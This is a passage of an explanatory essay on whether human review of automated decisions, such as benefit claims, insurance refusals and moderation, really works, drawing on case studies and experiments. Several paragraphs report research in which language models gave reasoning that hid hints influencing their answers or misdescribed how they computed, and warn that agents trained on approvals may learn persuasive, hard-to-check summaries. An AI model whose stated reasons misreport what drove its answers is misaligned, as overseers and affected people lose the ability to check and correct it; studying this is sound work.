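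Uncertain claims may also be hard for people. In the invented example, caseworkers performed as well on the 10,000 uncertain claims as on all 100,000. If they instead caught only 20 per cent of the errors in the uncertain claims and wrongly reversed 5 per cent of the correct decisions, they would fix 400 errors and create 400, so the office would pay for 10,000 reviews without reducing the total number of errors.

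One precaution is to keep checking some of the cases that the AI hasn't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated American food-assistance offices in which AI flagged likely payment errors and staff corrected them. When staff corrected 60 per cent of the real errors that AI had flagged, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 24. The simulation shows how much the results depend on reviewers, but it assumed their success rate instead of measuring it, so it can't show that real staff would do as well.

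### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a machine's answer influences reviewers, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it. Their mistakes are then more likely to differ from the machine's, and any disagreement is a useful warning of a possible error.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither of the first two had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of hiding the AI's result, because a third reader also gives each cancer another chance to be found.

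More invented figures show what the benefits office might gain. Suppose the system is wrong about 4 per cent of 100,000 claims, a caseworker who decides without seeing its answer is wrong about 10 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the only choices are to pay or refuse, they will disagree about 13,200 claims, including 3,600 of the system's 4,000 errors. A second official then decides those claims. If she gets 80 per cent of them right, she will get 2,640 wrong. Adding the 400 claims that both the system and the caseworker got wrong makes 3,040 errors, compared with 4,000 for the system alone.

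The second official must be right in at least about 73 per cent of the disagreements, because the system is right that often and the office would otherwise do better to follow it every time. The example assumes that the caseworkers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, which is optimistic because a false record can lead both to the same wrong decision. The office must also pay people to decide all 100,000 claims from scratch, which removes much of the reason for automating them. Having caseworkers decide first is more realistic for a few thousand serious cases, such as those in which a family could be evicted.

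Better tools for checking have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. With an existing display that listed the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A benefits office that evaluated such a tool by surveying its caseworkers might therefore overestimate how much it improved their accuracy.

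*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a more successful tool, for people reviewing requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. For each legal requirement, the tool cited the relevant parts of the file for reviewers to check. Across 204 paired comparisons, people who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they saved time. The reviewers were judging a lawyer's filing, so the result may not apply when people judge an AI's own decision.

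*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases the system is known to have got wrong, and ensuring that overriding it doesn't harm their careers when managers count the cases they finish. The career protection would address the incentive that Albright's work suggests. The training would supply some of the feedback missing from most experiments, if someone tells the reviewers how they did.

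The office can use the same cases to find out whether its review reduces errors. Planting wrong recommendations among real files, as in the earlier example where caseworkers caught 60 out of 200, measures only the catch rate. The office also needs to count how often caseworkers reverse recommendations it knows to be right. If they reversed 10 out of 1,000, *c* would be 30 per cent and *w* 1 per cent, and review would reduce errors wherever the system was wrong more than about 3.2 per cent of the time. The office could then compare that threshold with the system's error rate for each type of claim. It might find that its caseworkers improve decisions about self-employed people but make decisions about pensioners slightly worse.

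## Can human review survive volume, speed and loss of skill?

A test of how well the office's caseworkers catch errors applies only to the conditions in which they took it. They may catch fewer if the office later gives them twice as many files, shortens the time before decisions take effect, or lets the system do the work for years. Review can then become a formality even if the rule requiring it stays the same.

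### Minutes per claim

Reviewing all 100,000 claims for 20 minutes each takes about 33,300 hours. After leave, illness and training, a full-time reviewer might have 1,600 hours a year for the work, so the office needs about 21 reviewers. If it employs three, each claim gets less than three minutes.

Full review is possible but expensive. If each reviewer cost £45,000 a year, 21 would cost £945,000, or about £9.50 a claim, and the minister could decide whether to pay that. The office could instead review only its 20,000 refusals, which would take just over four reviewers.

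Human participation is impractical when hiring more people wouldn't help. That happens if an action is over before anyone can judge it, or if waiting for a person would cause the harm the decision is meant to prevent.

Checking a well-documented decision can be much quicker than making it from scratch, so Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, goes too far in arguing that an organisation with enough people to review every decision properly would have no need to automate. But an organisation that automates to save labour has an obvious reason to cut reviewers' time too.

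### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed caseworkers from most of the process to save money. Before it began, welfare officials compared their records with tax records and examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payment details. From September 2016, the welfare department began sending 20,000 notices a week, according to the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

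If someone didn't explain a mismatch between the two sets of records, the system took the pay their employer had reported and spread it evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. The system would treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she earned nothing. The law required the department to use her actual income in each fortnight, so averaging could produce a debt she didn't owe.

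Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, yet the department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them.

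A reviewer who had three minutes per file would probably not have helped, because anyone told to apply the averaging formula would have confirmed the debt. The older reviews protected people because officers gathered evidence. The department also chose to process so many files that it could not afford such reviews. The commission thought the 20,000 files already examined each year had probably yielded most of the money worth recovering.

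On appeal, tribunal members set aside some debts because income averaging alone couldn't prove them. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), officials carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the later phases, after the scheme's faults had become apparent.

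The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it.

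### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch affair, officials did decide the cases that a model selected. From 2013 to 2019, the model scored applications for childcare and rent benefits each month and sent the riskiest to staff. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, and that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore did not know what to check.

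An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found that the model had selected nearly 93,000 applications and that staff had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. Applicants lodged only 3,700 objections. The researchers compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 that the agency selected in other ways, and found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly.

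That finding barely vindicates the reviewers, because they were strict with both groups. Among childcare applicants who hadn't fully answered a request for information, staff reminded 71 of the 221 the model had selected but only 14 of the 197 in the comparison group. The rest could lose money without a reminder. The study didn't assess whether individual decisions were right, and its comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable. But only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected were also recognised victims of the affair, which suggests that most of the harm came from elsewhere.

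The compensation scheme gives unusually direct evidence of what hurried review can miss. Officials gave every applicant a quick first check and later a full assessment. In the full assessments, they recognised 14,805 parents as victims whom the quick check had missed, according to government answers in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. That is equal to about a third of the 43,753 victims recognised by the end of 2025, when the scheme had cost about €6.9 billion. The quick check was only a preliminary screen, but the victims it missed would have received nothing without the full assessment.

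More time would not have fixed harsh rules. An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives concluded that all three branches of the state, including the courts, had been blind to people and the law. The choice of whom to investigate also needs its own human control. In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) urged the tax authority to plan how it would test its automated selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

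### Insurance refusals in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal company records, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 100,000 hours if each refusal had taken 20 minutes. Software flagged claims whose treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered routine, low-cost services and denied nobody care because it took place after treatment, but a refusal could still leave patients with the bill.

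A US Senate subcommittee examined another insurer, UnitedHealthcare, in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). In 2020 the company refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay, such as a place in a nursing home. In 2022 it refused 22.7 per cent. It was automating parts of its review during those years, but the figures alone don't show that automation caused the rise.

Cigna's reviewers were licensed doctors, so the case also exposes a weakness in laws like California's, which allow only licensed professionals to deny treatment. A law that specifies who must decide should also require records of what that person opened and for how long. A 1.2-second review is good evidence that a doctor didn't think about the file, although spending twenty minutes on it doesn't prove that she did.

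### Content moderation and appeals

Social media platforms have a stronger claim that people can't decide first. If users publish 500 million posts a day and a moderator needs ten seconds for each, the platform would need about 185,000 moderators on shift every day. With enough money it could hire them, but each post would still have to wait its turn, which would ruin live conversation. If the platform published everything and waited for complaints instead, a video of an attack could reach millions of people before a moderator saw it.

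Platforms therefore let software make the first decision. As Clyde points out, the software flags suspicious posts and either removes them at once or passes them to a person. Moderators then apply a fixed list of removal policies under pressure to work fast. They have little power over the rules or which posts reach them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires human involvement in appeals against platforms' moderation decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automation. Under Article 20, that user, or someone who reported a post that the platform left up, has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and may not rely solely on automated means. Small companies are generally exempt. Users can also take a dispute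 to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

This arrangement directs human effort to cases that somebody contests, which greatly reduces the volume. But "supervision" need not mean that a person reads every complaint closely, so an understaffed platform could turn appeals into a formality too. An appeal also comes too late for some posts, such as an invitation to a protest the next day.

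The model suits the benefits office less well. A family can suffer more from a month without rent money than most users do from losing a post. The office also handles 400 claims a day rather than 500 million posts, so a person can review refusals before they take effect.

### When a veto comes too late

A veto works only if someone can notice a problem, understand it and stop the action before the harm is done. If this takes a supervisor four minutes and the action takes two seconds, a stop button doesn't help. Training might cut her time to three minutes, which is still far too slow.

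People who notice a fault quickly may still not know how to fix it, as the American trading firm Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a faulty update made its software send more than 4 million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff knew something was wrong but not what. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars.

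A limit set in advance, such as a maximum loss, could have stopped the trading without anyone having to work out what was wrong. For actions that take seconds, such limits are usually the only human control that can work.

Many fast decisions don't need to be fast, however. If the benefits system could order employers to deduct debts from wages, it might send a thousand orders in a minute, but holding them for three days would do no harm. An institution should have to show that a delay would do harm before it claims that a decision is too fast for human review. Emergency braking in a car easily meets that standard, but debt collection doesn't. Armies and trading firms are harder cases, because waiting puts them at a disadvantage against faster rivals.

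### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, because they consider people unreliable. They leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where little happens, so they are bad at watching for rare faults. Skills also fade without use. When the machine fails, the situation is likely to be unusual, so an operator who has had less practice needs more skill than before.

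Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to act. Institutions that automate to save on staff may therefore still have to spend heavily on training.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy offers some of the most direct evidence that using AI can erode people's skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before they had the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they used it for only some patients,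 and they found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they examined without it.

A fall of six percentage points within months is worrying, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the tool was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

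Older evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If welfare work is similar, a caseworker who has relied on the system for years will still know how to add up payslips, but may be slower to notice one that makes no sense.

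### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. People who supervise an agent usually also want it to finish a task for them, so they have a reason to keep approving. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them and repeatedly asks for permission, so users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers start to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

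Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. A tired supervisor approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training on her approvals would make the agent better at producing them, even if nobody intended it. Such summaries are harder to check properly.

The proposed remedies cover both the software and the workplace. A supervisor could record her own view before seeing the agent's. The agent could stop for approval only before consequential steps, and group related actions instead of interrupting her for each one. Automated checks could handle whatever needs no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, move people between assisted and unassisted work, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The person who approves an output should not be someone who benefits from it.

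An employer could also look for signs that review is failing. If the benefits office's average review time fell from nine minutes to four while caseworkers approved the same share of claims, either the claims had become easier or the caseworkers had stopped reading them. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, help the employer tell which. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Staff may also learn to leave files open longer to raise their recorded review times.

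People may find it harder to adapt to agents than to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts and its supervisor has to follow a plan already under way. Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that flexible systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes.

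The paper makes a good case that oversight can wear people down, but its evidence doesn't fully support its slogan that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of that evidence comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The paper also doesn't test its remedies together. Those that don't depend on a tired person's judgement, such as breaks and planted errors, look the most promising.

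### Practice without the machine

Airlines are the usual example of institutions that maintain skills, because their pilots still practise flying without the autopilot. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends requiring similar practice for people who supervise AI at work. It also recommends that oversight rules require them to show they can override the system.

In the benefits office, practice could also serve as a check on the system. Suppose the office employs five reviewers, who have 8,000 hours a year between them. If they spend a tenth of that time deciding randomly chosen claims without seeing the system's answer, at an hour each, they will make 800 independent decisions a year. If a second official correctly settles their disagreements with the system, the office can estimate a system error rate of 4 per cent to within about 1.4 percentage points. The remaining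 7,200 hours allow more than 21 minutes for each of the 20,000 refusals.

This takes far less work than reviewing every claim, and it keeps caseworkers in practice at reaching their own conclusions. But it does little for people whose claims aren't in the sample. Among 800 random claims, the office would expect to find about 32 of the system's 4,000 errors.

Practice also can't help staff keep a skill they never learned. An essay in Social Europe argues that institutions tend to cut junior posts first, because AI can most easily match the output of junior staff, and that those posts are where people learn judgement. Nobody notices the loss while the letters keep going out on time. The essay proposes a "dependency index", a regular measure of how much worse an institution's staff perform without the system.

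The benefits office could measure this during its practice hours, and could have new caseworkers decide claims alone for several months before they review the system's decisions. Both would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong. Without them, the director might order the office back to paper during a system failure and find that too few of her staff could decide a claim.

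## Can people understand what AI systems decide?

Making AI decisions understandable protects people only if it helps them notice when a decision is wrong. In experiments, some kinds of explanation help, but others make wrong answers more convincing.

### When explanations expose mistakes

People who receive an AI's answer can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's reasoning, or trust the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose by weighing the effort against the reward. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

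Researchers tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI by asking 731 people to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, which was sometimes wrong, and some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), because checking whether a line crosses a wall is far quicker than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, left, up") were no better than no explanation, because they were hard to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

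In the benefits office, a refusal letter that shows three payslips next to the income limit is like the highlighted route, while a long account of how the system weighed signs of fraud is more like the written directions.

Most chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, which has mixed effects. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions and a fictional AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

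| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more often with wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether the AI was right or wrong, while sources increased it only when the AI was right. People answered about 45 per cent of the questions correctly when they saw only the AI's answer, 48 per cent with an explanation and 53 per cent with sources. An office that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that explanations helped, even though they also led people to accept more wrong answers.

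Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Explanations helped people reject wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers with a visible contradiction, compared with 83 per cent of those with a consistent explanation. A model that contradicts itself less often is better, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

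The type of task matters too. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first asked 27 people to complete visual patterns. They got 37 per cent right working alone and 50 per cent right when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, at 49 per cent.

Explanations worked much better with verbal logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with help from an AI that was wrong about four of them. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5 per cent right, above the AI's own 60 per cent. The people who read explanations corrected 47.5 per cent of its errors, compared with 27.5 per cent for the others.

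These results fit the maze study, because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line but has to keep comparing a description of a visual pattern with the picture. Each group in the logic experiment had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors. Benefit decisions are mostly verbal, which is encouraging, but few claimants have as much time or incentive to check a decision as someone taking a paid test.

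Making people more cautious about AI advice doesn't solve the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes three interventions that each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants also became more confident after deciding badly.

Better models may not help either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's justification lets a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score among the worst on this measure. The readers were mostly other AI models, but 19 students also took part, using mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9 per cent with one. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but it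 did help to add information from outside them, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or the results of a fact check. This is another reason for the benefits office to attach evidence to a letter instead of improving its wording.

### Feeling informed without learning

People also judge their own understanding poorly. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 students and recent graduates learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle with one of four chatbots. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their explanations. On the puzzle they averaged 1.40 out of 4, the lowest score of any group.

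One of the other chatbots gave hints instead of full answers. Its users did more than one standard deviation better on the puzzle, without a matching rise in frustration. On the concept task, the differences between the four groups could have been due to chance. The study was small and was about learning, not reviewing decisions, but it suggests that an office should test its letters by asking claimants what would happen if they earned another £100 a month, rather than whether they found the letters clear.

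Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied its output. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to finish less of the task. A manager who judges caseworkers by how many files they complete will therefore tend to reward those who understand their files less well.

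### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A claimant who suspects that the system counted her nationality against her needs to know what the decision was actually based on. An explanation can help someone check an answer without showing this, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) notes that a language model's stated reasoning need not reflect what determined its answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal workings of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That was a valid way to get the right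 answer, but the model had used a different method.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, people reading the reasoning would not have known that the hint mattered.

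Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem in ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked the same question the other way round. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found such rationalisation in 13 per cent of question pairs for the small model GPT-4o-mini, but in 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

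The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible, because a model may rarely contradict itself on plain factual questions and still fail to mention something placed in its prompt that influenced its answer. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But they do show that good written reasoning isn't proof of how the model reached its answer, which also limits what anyone can learn by monitoring the reasoning.

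People misreport their reasons too. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Cox argues that a judge who knows why she ruled as she did may still have grounds for publishing different reasons. It would be unfair to hold machines to a standard of explanation that officials don't meet.

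However, as Huq points out, investigators can test a machine by changing its inputs, which is hard to do with an official. An office that relied on a language model's own account of a decision, without such tests, could easily fail to meet the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling's requirement to tell people the principles actually applied. It would be safer to have a rule-based program calculate the result and use the language model only to put that calculation into plain words.

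### A counterexample that took minutes to check

In mathematics, checking a result and understanding it are already separate tasks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July 2026, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The conjecture concerns maps that turn a set of numbers into another set of the same size, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If it is never zero, points that start close together end up in different places, so within a small enough region we can work backwards from the result to the starting point. The conjecture held that we could then work backwards everywhere.

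The counterexample turns three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, into three others. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, they are:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(3*u* + 1)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(3*u* + 1)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, so it meets the conjecture's condition. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all lead to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody given that result could tell which point produced it. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm this. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They report that other independent checks appeared on 20 July, the day Alpöge announced the map.

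None of this explains why the map works. Its determinant could have contained more than a thousand terms, but all of them cancel except the −2. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (21 July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the construction, presented this way, looks like "a massive miracle". He builds on an existing geometric explanation and tries to leave as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

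Tao starts from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example, we can get the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) by multiplying any one of its three factors by the product of the other two. So three different pairs give the same cubic, just as three starting points led to the same result above.

Suppose we know that the linear expression was *t* − 1, and somebody changes both expressions very slightly. The product might then be zero at 1.01, 2.02 and 2.99 instead of 1, 2 and 3. We can still tell that 1.01 belongs to the linear expression, because it is far from the other two. Small changes therefore cause no confusion, as long as the linear and quadratic expressions are never zero at the same place. We can reverse multiplication locally but not everywhere, and the counterexample needs both properties.

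The remaining step is to turn this into a map that takes in three numbers and gives out three. A linear and a quadratic expression have five coefficients between them, so Tao adds two conditions, leaving three free choices. One of these conditions also keeps the two expressions from both being zero at the same place. The allowed pairs form a curved space, which for one particular kind of second condition is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, though it looks nothing like it. Tao proves this by calculation but admits that he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

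A reader who follows this can see where the three starting points come from, as well as that the conjecture is false, and might try the same idea on other problems. Specialists understood it within about two days, and Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations. But this was a famous problem with a three-line answer, so it attracted some of the best mathematicians in the world. Years might pass before anyone explained a 200-page proof of an obscure theorem.

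### Should people keep directing science?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that people should direct science even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. In their view, one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world together, and to pass that understanding on, in the service of human ends. A store of correct answers that nobody can explain doesn't achieve this aim.

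They give three reasons why understanding matters. It is valuable in itself. It lets people notice and correct failures, including those of the AI they depend on. And a society can't govern itself if it can't question the knowledge it acts on. They concede that the second reason would weaken if people could reliably confirm that AI was accurate and shared their aims, but think the other two would remain.

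They use this to derive a test for delegating research to AI. The scientific community must still be able to explain, defend and contest the results without the AI, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide what the findings mean and which questions matter, though AI may suggest candidate questions. AI can do almost all the checking of whether results reproduce. Young researchers should do the work themselves until they are competent, partly because, in one experiment, people who had AI help with a new programming library understood it less well and saved no significant time.

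The most serious objection is that slower science could cost lives. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test doesn't stop anyone from using a treatment before scientists understand it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. They would label such findings "verified" but not yet "understood", require later papers that rely on them to disclose this, and pay researchers to explain them, starting with those whose failure would do the most damage. In an extreme emergency, a democratic decision could let AI do the research itself without waiting for people to understand it.

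This answers much of the objection but not all of it, as they acknowledge, because money spent explaining a drug that works can't be spent finding another. How much to spend on explanation depends on how likely the unexplained result is to fail and how much understanding is worth for its own sake. Someone who values science only for its cures would accept the first reason but not the second.

Another objection is that an AI that understood human values perfectly could choose better research questions than people do. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to a machine that predicts an election with certainty. Its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison is persuasive for large public priorities, such as how much to spend on cancer or energy. It is less persuasive for the thousands of small choices that researchers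 already make without consulting anyone, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that AI could make many of those.

Public agencies have less freedom than scientists to act on results they can't yet explain. A doctor can prescribe a drug that trials have shown to work, because the patient can consent and nobody has to explain how it works. An official who refuses someone help with rent must give them a legal reason that day. A benefits office could use an unexplained pattern to decide which claims to examine, but it shouldn't refuse a claim on that basis.

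### How well people understand the law now

AI should be compared with the legal system as it is, which many people can't follow. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) found in *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* that contracts contain far more rare words and nested clauses than other kinds of writing. A nested clause sits in the middle of another clause, as in "A claimant whose income, excluding any payment that the office has disregarded, exceeds the limit is not entitled." Readers understood and remembered less of passages with these features than of plainer versions with the same meaning, and the nested clauses hurt their memory most.

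In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), the same researchers found that lawyers also understood and remembered plain versions better, and considered them just as enforceable. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from habit, not only from the subject. Statutes have the same faults. The researchers examined American federal laws passed between 1951 and 2022 and found no sign that decades of campaigning for plain language had made them easier to read.

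Official letters that are hard to understand can also stop people from getting what the law gives them. Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority to send new letters to 35,050 people who had received a notice about a tax credit they seemed entitled to but had not claimed it. Simpler letters led more of them to claim. In New York, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that redesigning a court summons to make the date and the consequences of not appearing easier to see reduced missed appearances by about 13 per cent. These are good tests of whether people understand a document, because they measure what people did instead of whether they liked the form.

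AI could easily make an office's letters clearer, since a language model can rewrite them in plain words for almost nothing. But a plain summary can leave out an exception that applies to the reader. If the letter and the statute disagree, the statute normally decides the claim, so a claimant who trusted the letter may be worse off. Someone who knows the law needs to check the standard wording, and the office should correct any claim that its summary damaged.

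Even a badly written statute is better than rules only a vendor can interpret, because independent lawyers can still read it and argue about it in public.

### What people can understand today, and at what cost

A claimant can understand a decision that applies a known rule to known facts, and the office can make that possible cheaply. If a caseworker spent three minutes on each of the 20,000 refusals, attaching the right payslips and checking the calculation, the work would take 1,000 hours a year and cost about £28,000 at the earlier rates of £45,000 and 1,600 hours per reviewer. Testing the letters on volunteers would cost more, but the office would need to do it only when the wording changed.

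She could also ask an AI adviser of her own to check the letter, though such advisers can be too trusting. Liu and Gao asked AI models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from another program. When a note falsely stated that a safeguard was present, the share of real flaws that some models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. One model regained 12 percentage points of accuracy when it checked each note separately against the code. A claimant's adviser should likewise compare each statement in the letter with her payslips before judging the whole decision.

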